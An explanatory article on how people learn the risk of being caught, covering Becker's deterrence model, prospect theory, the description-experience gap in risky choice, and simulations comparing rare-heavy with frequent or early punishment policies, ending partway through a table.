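# Underweighting of rare detection when the risk of being caught is learned from experience

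## Stated risk and experienced risk of being caught

Deterrence means discouraging people from breaking rules through the prospect of a penalty. How well it works depends on the size of the penalty and on the detection probability, which is the chance that an enforcer catches and penalises a given violation. Penalty size and detection probability together make up the sanction risk.

People can learn the probability of being caught by being told it or by breaking the rule repeatedly and seeing what happens. The difference matters most when the probability is small. In studies of choices between gambles, people who read that an outcome is rare tend to act as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about the same outcome by trying tend to act as if it were less likely than it is. The same rare, heavy fine could therefore deter people who read about the risk in a notice but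 not those who learn it by breaking the rule.

### The standard account of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

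EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings in, f is the money equivalent of the punishment, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns an amount into its worth to the person. Economists call someone risk neutral who values a gamble at its average payoff. For such a person the formula shrinks to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected fine, and the expected fine is just the detection probability multiplied by the size of the fine. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, works it through for a fine of $1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of conviction: as a first approximation, the expected punishment is $100.

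A risk-neutral person cares only about the product of the detection probability p and the fine f, so an authority can halve p, double f and deter just as much while spending less on police and courts. Becker concluded that if offenders were risk neutral, the cheapest policy would set detection close to zero and raise the punishment to match. This is the economic case for rare heavy enforcement (a low detection probability with a large fine) over frequent light enforcement (a high detection probability with a small one). Stigler saw a limit to this, because a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000.

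Becker also doubted that real offenders are risk neutral. People with experience of the courts commonly held that a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does, and the crime statistics he cited mostly supported this view. In his framework, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. Learning from experience is another possible explanation, because someone who has broken a rule many times and never paid the large fine may ignore the fine even if they don't like risk.

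The formula requires a value for p but does not describe how a person arrives at one. Becker explicitly did not assume perfect knowledge. But a mistaken p leads to a mistaken choice, and whether people systematically misjudge small values of p is a question for psychology.

### A small gain against a rare fine

In a simple example, breaking a rule earns 1 point, the detection probability is 0.05 and the fine is 30 points. The expected fine is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, so a violation loses half a point on average. Yet 19 violations in 20 go undetected and earn 1 point, while the other one brings a net loss of 29. A person who breaks the rule 20 times and is fined once gains 19 points, loses 29 and ends up 10 points worse off than someone who always complied.

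A violation breaks even when the detection probability is 1/30, or about 3.3%. A person can therefore keep breaking the rule without believing that detection is impossible. Treating the true 5% as 3% is enough, because at 3% a violation would gain a tenth of a point on average.

If a notice on the wall states the gain, the fine and the 5% chance of being caught, a person who reads it and then chooses is making a decision from description. Without the notice, the person can learn these only by breaking the rule and seeing what happens, and any choice to break it again is a decision from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the distinction with vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor knows the same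 statistic but also remembers many vaccinated children who had no seizure, so the parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though both have the facts right.

With rule breaking, unlike vaccination, a person who complies with the rule in the example learns nothing about detection unless they watch what happens to other people. They can learn from their own experience only by breaking the rule, and each violation has real consequences, good or bad.

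### Small probabilities, read and lived through

The best-known theory of how people treat stated probabilities is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Its central device is the decision weight, a number that researchers infer from a person's choices and that measures how much an outcome counts in them. The weight need not equal the probability, and it need not equal the probability that the person would give if asked. Small probabilities get more weight than they deserve and large ones get less. In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weights from the choices of 25 people. A 5% chance of losing $100, which costs $5 on average, was as bad to the median subject as a sure loss of $8. For losses they fitted the curve

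w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69

which turns a probability of 0.05 into a weight of about 0.11. They also estimated that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that the value of an amount grows a little more slowly than the amount itself (as its 0.88th power). With these median figures, one violation in the example has a value of about 0.79 for the likely gain minus 2.25 × 0.11 × 19.4 for the possible net loss of 29. The total is about −4, the same value as a sure loss of roughly 2 points. The true average loss is half a point. On this theory someone who reads the notice should find the violation about four times worse than it is. The subjects were choosing between hypothetical gambles and their individual choices were noisy, so the exact multiple should not carry much weight. The direction was consistent, though: 80% of their choices about improbable losses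 avoided the risk.

Learning from experience seemed to reverse this. In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people learn about gambles from the outcomes of their own repeated choices, a feedback design, and reported that they underweighted small probabilities. One choice was between 3 for sure and an 80% chance of 4, where the rare event was the 20% chance of getting nothing. The gamble was chosen by 63% of these people, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, where people read the odds. Hertwig and colleagues then had 50 students draw outcomes free of charge for as long as they liked before making one choice that counted, a sampling design, while 50 others read descriptions of the same gambles. The problem most like a fine offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble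 was taken by 72% of those who learned by drawing and 36% of those who read the odds. Later studies found the same pattern, but the average difference, called the description-experience gap, was smaller than in this first experiment, and researchers disputed its causes.

Hertwig and Erev (2009) observe in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* that when people choose from experience, they, like honeybees, tend to prefer whichever option seems to do better most of the time. A violation that leaves the offender better off 19 times in 20 is such an option. Ido Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most people who have feedback behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

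### Sampling error, underestimation and underweighting

Anyone who keeps breaking the rule in the example acts as if the detection probability were below 1 in 30. The choices alone do not reveal why. When Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the 2004 data, they separated three steps that lie between the true probability of an event and its effect on a choice. A person sees the event with some frequency. From that they judge how likely it is. Then they give the judged probability some weight in choosing. If p is the true probability, s the frequency seen, j the judged probability and w the weight, the total error is

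w − p = (s − p) + (j − s) + (w − j)

and a person can go wrong at any of the three steps. The table gives one case of each for the rule in the example, and adds a fourth person who makes no error at all. All four keep breaking the rule.

| Case | True detection probability | Fines in the violations seen | Probability the person would state | Probability that fits their choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
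| Sampling error | 5% | 0 in 10 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Underestimation | 5% | 5 in 100 | 2% | 2% |
| Underweighting | 5% | 5 in 100 | 5% | below 3.3% |
| Detection too rare to deter | 2% | 2 in 100 | 2% | 2% |

Sampling error is the difference between how often an event occurs in the outcomes seen and its true probability. The person with ten violations and no fines has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a short record, but when detection is rare, most short records contain no fines. In the 2004 experiment, one option paid 32 with a probability of 0.1. The median participant drew from it seven times, and 18 of the 25 people who faced the problem never saw the 32. As far as they could tell, the option paid nothing, so they had no reason to want it. Sampling error can also make detection seem more likely than it is. A person fined on the second violation has seen a detection rate of 50% and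 may never try again.

Underestimation means believing or stating that a probability is lower than it is. The person in the table has seen five fines in a hundred violations but, when asked, puts the rate at two in a hundred. This is probably the weakest of the three explanations. In the sampling experiments that Hertwig and Erev review, people's estimates of rare events were about right or slightly too high compared with what they had seen, and other studies of frequency judgements often find overestimation.

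Underweighting means choosing as if an event were less likely than it is, even if one would state its probability correctly. For example, someone who has seen five fines in a hundred may say the risk is 5% but break the rule again as if it were lower. Hertwig and colleagues argued that this can happen to people whose estimates are accurate, because recent outcomes may count for more than old ones and a rare event is seldom among the most recent. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, likewise argue that sampling error does not fully explain underweighting. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, are more sceptical of the idea that people believe one thing and choose another. They found that people's beliefs were consistent with their choices but could fail to match the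 environment.

The term "underweighting" can mislead because researchers often infer it by comparing choices with the true probabilities, which the experimenter knows and the participant does not. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, note that the weights in such comparisons are "as if" weights and do not refer to the frequencies that people actually met. By that measure, the person with ten unpunished violations underweights detection too, although nothing is wrong with how they weigh what they know. A person can even overweight what they saw and still appear to underweight the truth. For example, someone who has seen one fine in a hundred violations might act as if the rate were 2%. They give the fines twice the weight that the observed frequency warrants, yet they still break a rule that is not worth breaking at the true rate of 5%.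 Fox and Hadar believe that this explains nearly all of the 2004 result, with sampling error producing the shortfall and ordinary prospect-theory weighting applied on top.

The last row of the table needs no psychological explanation. At a detection probability of 2%, the expected fine is 0.6 points and a violation gains 0.4 points on average, so a well-informed risk-neutral person should keep breaking the rule. To deter that person, the authority would have to raise the fine above 50 points or detect more than 1 violation in 30. Such a low detection rate is not necessarily an oversight. Stigler points out that enforcement costs money and that society therefore settles for less than complete compliance, and Becker treats the number of offences to tolerate as one of the choices a sensible policy has to make. Outside the laboratory, where researchers seldom know the true detection probability,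 people who keep breaking a rule may be misjudging the risk of a rare fine or correctly judging that the expected fine is smaller than the gain.

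## Why small samples leave out rare detections

In the running example, a violation earns 1 point, the detection probability is 5% and the fine is 30 points. Someone who breaks the rule five times has a 0.95^5, or 77%, chance of never being fined. After 20 violations, that chance is 0.95^20, or 36%. Both figures assume that each violation is detected independently of the others.

### Right on average, wrong for most people

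Suppose that 100 people each break the rule five times, with a 5% chance of being fined each time. On average, about 77 of them pay no fine, 20 pay one, and 2 or 3 pay two or more, so they see detection rates of 0%, 20%, and 40% or more, respectively. These rates average 5% across the group, but nobody sees a rate of 5%, and more than three quarters see one that is too low.

People who have seen too many fines do not make up for those who have seen none. Someone who puts the detection probability at 20% complies, but so does someone who correctly puts it at 5%, because 5% is already above the break-even point. But an estimate of zero turns someone who should comply into a violator. An authority that surveyed the 100 people could therefore find their average estimate accurate and still face 77 violators.

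The skew fades slowly as records get longer. According to Erev, most samples of size k leave out an event of probability p as long as (1 − p)^k is above one half. This holds for up to 13 outcomes when the detection probability is 5%, and up to 68 when it is 1%. At 5%, among 100 people with 20 violations each, about 36 have never been fined, 38 have been fined once (the true rate) and 26 have been fined more than once.

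### Choosing what did best in five recalled outcomes

Someone who has committed several hundred violations has enough experience to estimate a 5% detection rate. According to the reliance-on-small-samples hypothesis, that person may still act like a beginner, because people choose whichever option did best in the few past outcomes they recall. Researchers disagree about how much behaviour the hypothesis explains, but it makes exact predictions.

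In a simple version, a person recalls five past violations at random, adds up the gains and losses, and breaks the rule again if the total is above zero, which is what complying would have brought. Five is a reasonable number to assume because in *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010), a model that drew equally often from each option best matched the choices people made after free sampling when it drew five times from each.

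Under the original policy, with a detection probability of 5% and a fine of 30, five recalled violations without a fine add up to 5 points. One fine among them lowers the total to −25. The person therefore breaks the rule only when the sample contains no fine, which happens 77% of the time. If the authority instead detects half of all violations, with a fine of 3, the expected fine is still 1.5. One fine in the sample then leaves a total of 2, but two leave −1. The person breaks the rule only when the sample contains at most one fine, which has a probability of 6/32, or 19%.

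The table applies the same recall rule to other policies with an expected fine of 1.5 points. Under each, a violation loses half a point on average, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would comply.

| Detection probability | Fine (points) | Share of choices that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 95% |
| 5% | 30 | 77% |
| 10% | 15 | 59% |
| 25% | 6 | 24% |
| 50% | 3 | 19% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0% |

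Becker's saving halves the detection probability and doubles the fine, which moves the policy up this table. Going from 10% to 5% raises violations from 59% to 77%. The size of a rare fine also hardly matters to people who choose this way. Any fine above 5 points outweighs the gains from five violations, so at a detection probability of 5%, a fine of 30, 300 or 3,000 points produces the same 77%. A larger fine has no effect on samples that leave it out.

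Recalling more outcomes tends to reduce violations, though not steadily. With 20 recalled violations, the share of choices that break the rule falls to 36%. With 31 it rises to 54%, because the gains from 31 violations outweigh a single fine, so only samples with two or more fines deter. Even with 100 recalled violations, about 26% of samples make breaking the rule look better. The average loss from a violation is only half a point, while a single fine is 30 points, so it takes a very long record to show reliably that violations lose points on average.

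The same recall rule leaves out rare escapes when detection is common. Suppose the authority catches 95% of violations, a caught violator loses 1 point overall, and one who escapes gains 30. A violation then brings 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.55 points on average, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would commit it. But 77% of samples of five contain no escape, and a person who recalls such a sample complies.

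In *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020), groups of four played a game about health rules in a pandemic. A reckless choice earned 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points 2% of the time, and only 9% of choices were responsible. In another version, a simulated phone app took 1.2 points from reckless players 95% of the time and gave them 24 points otherwise. The average payoff of a reckless choice barely changed, from −0.22 to −0.16 points, but the share of responsible choices rose to 60%. A recall rule with five outcomes predicted 78% responsible choices. It got the direction right but overstated the effect, probably because people's choices are noisier than the rule assumes. The sampling and weighting model, which adds noise and some attention to the long-run average, predicted 55%.

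### The sampling and weighting model

Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, used this model to compare ways of allocating a limited number of punishments. It is a simplified form of the benchmark model for repeated choices set by the organisers of the choice prediction competition. That benchmark predicted the choices better than the winning entry did. On each trial, simulated people, or agents, choose between obeying and breaking a rule, knowing only the outcomes of earlier trials.

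On any trial an agent either explores, which means choosing at random, or exploits what it has learned. The probability of exploring on trial t is

P(explore at t) = ε^((t − 1)/(t + T^δ))

where T is the number of trials the agent expects and ε and δ are parameters. On the first trial the exponent is 0, so the agent is certain to explore. Over time the exponent approaches 1 and the probability falls towards ε. The term T^δ slows the fall when the agent expects a long series of choices. With 200 trials, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.55, the probability of exploring is 32% on trial 20, 15% on trial 100 and 12% on trial 200.

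An agent that exploits draws a sample of m past trials, where m is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to κ. The first draw is always the most recent trial. The other m − 1 draws come at random from all past trials, and the same trial can come up more than once. The agent then works out a subjective value for each option j,

SV(j, t) = w × GM(j, t) + (1 − w) × SM(j, t)

where GM is the grand mean, the average payoff from the option over all earlier trials, and SM is its average payoff in the sample. The agent picks the option with the higher value. The simulations used κ = 8 and w = 0.25 as their baseline. The article's text gives slightly different figures for two parameters, κ = 9 and δ = 0.5, from those in its table of results. The figures here follow the table.

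The full record has little influence on the agent's choice. In the running example, an agent with 40 violations and two fines has a grand mean of −0.5 points, which is exactly the true average. If its sample contains no fine, the sample mean is 1, and the subjective value of breaking the rule is 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.625. Compliance is worth 0, so the agent breaks the rule. The grand mean could outweigh a sample without fines only if it were below −3, which would require fines for more than 13% of violations. With samples of one to eight trials and a detection rate of 5%, about 80% of samples contain no fine. The agent therefore breaks the rule on most of the trials in which it relies on what it has learned, even though its full record is accurate and violations lose points on average.

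*A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* presents a later version of the model in Erev et al. (2010) that uses even smaller samples, of one to three trials, and adds inertia. With probability π^Surprise, an agent repeats its last choice without drawing a sample. Here π is a personal trait between 0 and 1, and Surprise runs from 0, when the latest payoffs match earlier ones, to 1. Adding inertia improved the fit to the choices of 120 people, who repeated their previous choice 75% of the time. If rule breaking works the same way, a run of unpunished violations is unsurprising and would tend to become a habit, while a fine would prompt the person to reconsider.

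### Spending punishments evenly or early

The 2010 simulation put four agents through 200 trials. Breaking the rule saved 2 points, and the fine was 3 points. The authority could punish an average of one violation per trial, or 200 in all. Under the uniform policy, it punished one randomly chosen violator on each trial. Under the early policy, which Erev and colleagues call gentle continuous punishment, it punished every one of the first 200 violations. If people are rational and know that the authority will do this, nobody wants to be the first to break the rule, so the authority never has to use up its punishments.

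The agents broke the rule in 79% of their choices under the uniform policy and in 10% under the early one. Underweighting does not explain most of this difference. Under the uniform policy, an agent that breaks the rule alone is certain to be fined. When all four break it, each has a one-in-four chance of being fined, so the expected fine is 0.75 points against a gain of 2. With two violators, the expected fine is 1.5. Breaking the rule is therefore worthwhile whenever at least one other agent breaks it, and well-informed rational agents could also end up breaking it often. The early policy prevents this by making the first violations unprofitable for everyone.

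The remaining 10% comes from exploration. The formula gives an average exploration probability of about 20% over the 200 trials, and an exploring agent breaks the rule half the time. Lowering ε to 0.01 in the simulation reduced violations under the early policy to 3%, and raising it to 0.3 increased them to 21%. Changing the sample size did not affect the 10%, as expected when punishment is certain and every sample of violations therefore contains it. The uniform policy roughly matched the early one only in the variant where agents responded just to the latest trial (12% against 10%).

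The early policy needs enough punishments to last through the agents' first experiments. With an average of 0.3 punishments per trial, it still led to far fewer violations than the uniform policy (32% against 89%). With 0.1 per trial, or 20 punishments for four agents over the whole simulation, the punishments ran out before the agents had learned much, and the violation rate was 83% under the early policy and 89% under the uniform policy.

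Another set of simulations covered rare detection by varying the detection probability while keeping the expected fine at 3 points. At a probability of 0.1, for example, the fine was 30 points.

| Detection probability | Fine (points) | Violations, uniform policy | Violations, early policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 60% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 80% | 11% |

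In the first row, the agents under the early policy act against their own interest. They break the rule in 54% of 800 choices, or about 430 times, and a detection probability of 0.1 leads to about 43 punishments. The authority has 200 available, so it never runs out, and every violation carries an expected fine of 3 points for a gain of 2. The simple recall rule with five outcomes predicts a similar violation rate of 0.9^5, or 59%.

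Erev and colleagues conclude that the early policy is ineffective when the detection probability is below 0.3, because rarely detected agents have little chance to learn that violations lead to punishment. The simulation did not test probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 0.3 the early policy still cut violations by more than half, so its advantage disappears somewhere in between. The policies also converge because the authority seldom catches more than one of the four agents on the same trial when detection is rare. It can therefore punish nearly everyone it catches even under the uniform policy, and the two policies result in almost the same fines.

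The early policy worked better when the simulation included agents that learned from other agents' outcomes or worked out the best reply to the others' behaviour, but only when the detection probability was above about 0.3 and the authority had more than half a punishment per trial. Two learning models that do not sample from memory also predicted an advantage for early punishment. A laboratory version of the baseline simulation, run with 80 students, gave a similar result.

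### What a clean record justifies

Judging whether someone underweights detection or reasons well from a short record requires a benchmark for how much a clean record should lower their estimate of the risk of being caught.

A common way to estimate the detection probability is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first violation. After n violations and no fines, the mean of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2). For 20 violations this is 1/22, or about 4.5%. But at a detection probability of 14%, a person would still get through 20 violations without a fine about one time in 20, so 14% is roughly the upper 95% bound. (A bound calculated from the uniform prior is slightly lower, at 13%.) After five violations without a fine, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%, and the upper bound is about 45%.

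By this benchmark, 20 undetected violations are not enough reason to keep breaking the rule in the example. The estimated risk of being caught is then 1/22, so the expected fine is 1.36 points, still more than the gain of 1. The estimate falls below the break-even point of 1/30 only after the 29th undetected violation. If the true rate is 5%, about 23% of people who broke the rule 29 times would never have been caught, and they would underestimate the risk despite having reasoned well.

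The uniform prior is a strong assumption, however. It implies an average initial estimate of 50%, at which breaking this rule even once would look absurd. Suppose instead that a person initially believes the rate is about 5% and gives this belief as much weight as 20 observed violations. After n clean violations the estimate is 1/(20 + n), which reaches the break-even point after only 10. After 20 it is 2.5%, and breaking the rule again is reasonable. The same record can therefore be evidence for or against underweighting, depending on the person's initial belief, which a researcher who sees only the choices does not know.

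### Stopping after the first fine

The calculations for 100 people assumed that each person committed the same number of violations. In practice, people decide after each outcome whether to continue. A fine is a good reason to stop, and stopping changes what they learn.

Suppose everyone in the example breaks the rule until their first fine and then stops. Someone fined on the tenth violation has seen a detection rate of 10%, twice the true rate of 5%. The average rate people have seen when they stop is −p × ln(p)/(1 − p), where p is the detection probability. For p = 5%, this is about 16%, more than three times the true rate. About 62% of people stop before their 20th violation, having seen a detection rate above 5%. Because they no longer break the rule, they never get the unpunished violations that would lower their estimate. Someone whose record makes detection look too rare keeps breaking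 the rule and will probably be fined eventually, which tends to correct the error.

In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid afterwards avoids cold ones too. The effect works against the neglect of rare detections. If a single fine ended a person's violations, rare heavy enforcement would succeed in the long run, since fewer than 5% of people would get through 60 violations without one. But under the recall rule, the fine is only one outcome among many and most samples leave it out, so the person goes back to breaking the rule.

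The benchmark model in the competition paper by Erev and colleagues includes both forces. An earlier version gave recent outcomes no special role and predicted too many risky choices, so the organisers made every sample include the latest experience with each option. A bad outcome then affects choices for longer than a good one, because the agent avoids the option and the bad outcome remains its latest experience with it. In the running example, an agent that had just paid the fine would comply until it happened to explore. Late in a long series, it would explore on about 12% of trials and choose violation on half of those, so it would take roughly 17 trials to violate again. That violation would go unpunished 95% of the time. The fine would then no longer be the latest experience with violation, and later samples could leave it out.

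Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Quantitative predictions in social science, and the choice prediction competition* (2008), Erev, Ert and Roth had 100 students choose repeatedly between a sure payoff and a gamble, showing them only the payoff from the option they chose. The share of risky choices usually fell over the 100 trials. The fall was clear when the gamble's better outcome was either very likely or very unlikely, but not at middling probabilities. *On the decision to explore new alternatives* (2013) reports that people explored new options less over time even when exploring was always best, but still explored a little when it was never worthwhile.

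How long a first fine deters someone therefore depends partly on what they see after they stop breaking the rule. If they watch other people break it, they keep seeing outcomes without taking any risk, and if they had overestimated the chance of being caught, their estimate can come down.

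## What laboratory gambles show about stated and sampled odds

The recall rule predicts that people who learn about a rare fine by breaking a rule will often act as if the fine did not exist. Researchers can test this with gambles because they set the odds, record every outcome a person sees, and can give someone else the same odds in writing.

One of these gambles is a choice between losing 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32. It closely resembles a driver's choice between paying a 3-point parking charge and risking a 32-point fine. Not paying loses the driver 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the charge.

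### The same odds, read or discovered

Barron and Erev gave this choice to 24 people in a 2003 experiment. Each person chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. After each press, the screen showed what the chosen button had paid but not what the other would have paid. Barron and Ursino report that people took the gamble in 60% of these choices. The recall rule with five outcomes predicts 59%.

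Unlike someone who reads about a gamble and chooses once, these people learned the odds from outcomes and chose repeatedly. To separate the two differences, Hertwig and colleagues used Barron and Erev's problems but had participants choose only once per problem, after either reading the odds or drawing free samples. Each student faced three of the six problems, so each figure for these two groups comes from 25 people. A point was worth 2 cents, so losing 32 points meant losing 64 cents.

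The table shows how often people took the gamble in the four problems that offered a sure alternative. The last column is the share of all choices in Barron and Erev's experiment.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Read the odds | Drew samples, chose once | Chose 400 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% | 40% |
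| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% | 27% |

The two loss problems amount to a comparison of enforcement policies. In both, refusing to pay 3 points loses 3.2 points on average, but one policy is rare and heavy (a 10% chance of losing 32) and the other is frequent and light (an 80% chance of losing 4). People who read the odds refused less often under the rare heavy policy, 36% against 72%. The pattern reversed for people who drew samples (72% against 44%) and people who chose repeatedly (60% against 40%). If drivers behaved like this, the policy that deterred them more would depend on whether they had read the odds or learned them by parking. Nobody in these experiments was breaking a rule, and the stakes were small, so the percentages probably don't carry over.

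The gain problems follow the same pattern. The two remaining problems had no sure option. Given a 20% chance of 4 or a 25% chance of 3, 64% of readers and 44% of samplers chose the 4, a difference that could be chance. Given a 2.5% chance of 32 or a 25% chance of 3, 64% of readers and 12% of samplers chose the 32. The gap between readers and samplers averaged 36 percentage points over all six problems. Because the samplers' choices correlated strongly with those in Barron and Erev's experiment (r = 0.93), Hertwig and colleagues concluded that experience itself, not repetition, led people to neglect rare events.

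The samplers drew a median of only 15 times per problem, and 78% of the time the rare event came up less often than its probability implied. Of the 25 people who sampled the fine-like gamble, 12 saw the loss of 32 less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the other 13 (46%) took it, not far above the 36% of readers who did, and with groups this small that difference could easily be chance. Most of the gap between samplers and readers in this problem therefore came from people whose samples contained too few losses.

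### How large the gap is

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled studies that used the sampling design, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between choices based on stated odds and those based on sampled odds averaged 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe, and 7 points when both were risky. Hertwig and Wulff give similar averages for repeated choice with partial feedback, 22.7 and 7.9 points. In the sampling design, the gap averaged 13.3 points for problems whose rare event had a probability of 5% or less.

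The 36-point gap between choices from stated and sampled odds in the 2004 experiment is about twice the average gap for choices between a risky and a safe option. One reason may be that Hertwig and colleagues took their problems from Barron and Erev, who had already found that people neglected rare events in them.

Which average gap applies to rule breaking depends on what happens to people who comply. A parking charge is the same every time, so the driver compares a gamble with a sure loss, and the gap of around 20 points is the more relevant estimate. A courier who keeps to the speed limit may lose pay for arriving late, so both options are risky, and the smaller gap of 7 or 8 points is probably a better guide.

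### The case for sampling error

Fox and Hadar attributed the 2004 result to sampling error followed by ordinary prospect-theory weighting. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies people had seen, prospect theory accounted for the choices. On this view, people who learn from experience weigh rare events just as people who read the odds do, but they start from different information.

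Averaging can make people who sample a gamble seem to weigh probabilities differently from people who are told the odds, even when both groups weigh them the same way, as Aydogan and Gao (2020) explain in *Experience and rationality under risk*. Suppose an event has a probability of 10% and each person draws five times. Half never see the event, and the other half see it once, a rate of 20%. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for losses, a rate of 20% gets a weight of about 0.26 and a rate of zero gets none, so the samplers' average weight is 0.13. Someone who is told the probability is 10% gives it a weight of 0.17. The samplers as a group therefore seem less sensitive to the event, although the average rate they see is exactly 10% and they all use the same curve as people who are told the odds.

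If Fox and Hadar are right, the gap should disappear once readers and samplers have the same information. *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig, 2009) collects results from five teams' experiments, some of which tested this. Draw counts are totals for both options, and are medians unless the experimenters fixed the number.

| Experiment | Draws per problem | Information given to readers | Gap (points) |
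|---|---|---|---|
| Hertwig and colleagues | 15 | true odds | 36 |
| Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) | 17 | true odds | 38 |
| Hau and others (2008), first study | 11 | true odds | 27 |
| Hau and others (2008), second study | 33 | true odds | 13 |
| Hau and others (2008), third study | 100 (fixed) | true odds | 15 |
| Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) | 15 | true odds | 24 |
| Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) | 15 | summary of one sampler's draws | 5 to 6 |
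| Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) | 19 | true odds | 31 |
| Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) | 80 (fixed, matching the true odds) | true odds | 19 |

Rakow, Demes and Newell's results support Fox and Hadar. The gap nearly vanished when each reader received a summary of the outcomes one sampler had drawn. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart's results count against Fox and Hadar. Everyone drew 40 times from each button and the outcomes matched the true odds exactly, but a gap of 19 points remained. In the 2008 study with 100 draws, the gap was 15 points, no smaller than at a median of 33 draws.

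The two kinds of test may disagree because a short sample often leaves out the rare event. A summary of that sample leaves it out too, so neither the reader nor the sampler can overweight or underweight it. A matched sample always contains the event, so it is the better test of whether people neglect a risk they have met. The summary is closer to the situation of a driver who has parked without paying seven times and never been fined.

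Even a perfectly matched sample does not give people the same knowledge as a description. Someone who reads a description knows that the odds are exact and the list of outcomes is complete, but someone who has drawn 40 times does not know whether the next draw could bring something new. Hadar and Fox later made this objection to most of the evidence for the gap in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, likewise distinguish how people receive information from what information they receive. They argue that people should be less confident that one option is better on average when they have sample frequencies than when they have true probabilities. A driver with 40 unpunished violations should therefore be less sure about the detection rate than a driver who has read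 the official figure, even if both would name the same number.

### Choosing after seeing every outcome

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by letting people see every outcome. In an experiment with 121 students, Barron and Ursino first had each person make 13 choices to find an amount X that made a 90% chance of X as attractive as a 10% chance of $40. They then lowered X by two cents and offered the two gambles again. Some students read the odds. The others emptied two boxes of 100 balls, one at a time, with pencil and paper at hand, knowing that the same balls would go back in before the draw that counted.

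Of the people who read the odds, 52% chose the gamble on $40, compared with 35% of those who had emptied the boxes. In a second version, with a 20% chance of $20, the figures were 59% and 40%. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because everyone who emptied the boxes saw the $40 exactly 10 times in 100.

The result is less clear evidence of underweighting. The students had set X while reading odds, when people tend to overweight a 10% chance. Someone who gave that chance its correct weight after sampling would therefore prefer the safer option, even without underweighting it. Aydogan and Gao point out that the experiment shows only that rare outcomes count for less after sampling than after reading, not that they count for less than they should. The "safe" option also had a 10% chance of paying nothing, and neglecting that chance would make the option more attractive. Finally, all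 the outcomes were gains.

Aydogan and Gao measured probability weights directly. They first estimated how much each of 88 students valued different sums of money. They then offered each student choices in which taking a gamble implied overweighting a probability and refusing it implied underweighting it. Half the students read the contents of urns with 20 balls, and the other half drew every ball. Those who drew the balls overweighted rare outcomes less than those who read the contents. They clearly underweighted chances of 20%, but there was no convincing evidence that they underweighted chances of 5% or 10%. The results suggest that experience weakens the usual overweighting without reversing it.

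Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description–Experience gap*, tried to separate the causes of the gap. They assigned 198 people to five groups, which all valued gambles on decks of 40 virtual cards. Everyone knew the prizes, which were never negative and went up to £16. One group read the odds. A second drew the whole deck, knew this, and had a record of the cards on the screen while choosing. A third did the same without the record. A fourth drew the whole deck and had the record but did not know that the deck was complete. A fifth drew only 18 cards.

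Neighbouring groups differed in one factor: the form of the information, memory, uncertainty about the odds, or sampling error. The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average of 9.7 points over all problems in the 2018 meta-analysis. Every factor moved choices in the expected direction, but only sampling error, seeing the rare event less often than its true probability implied, had a statistically significant effect when tested alone.

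Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights. In a gamble with a 95% chance of £16, the 5% chance of getting nothing is more like a rare fine than a rare prize is. In the table, the weight on getting nothing is 1 minus the median weight they estimated for the 95% chance.

| Information | Weight on a 5% chance of nothing | Weight on a 5% chance of £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the odds | 0.37 | 0.12 |
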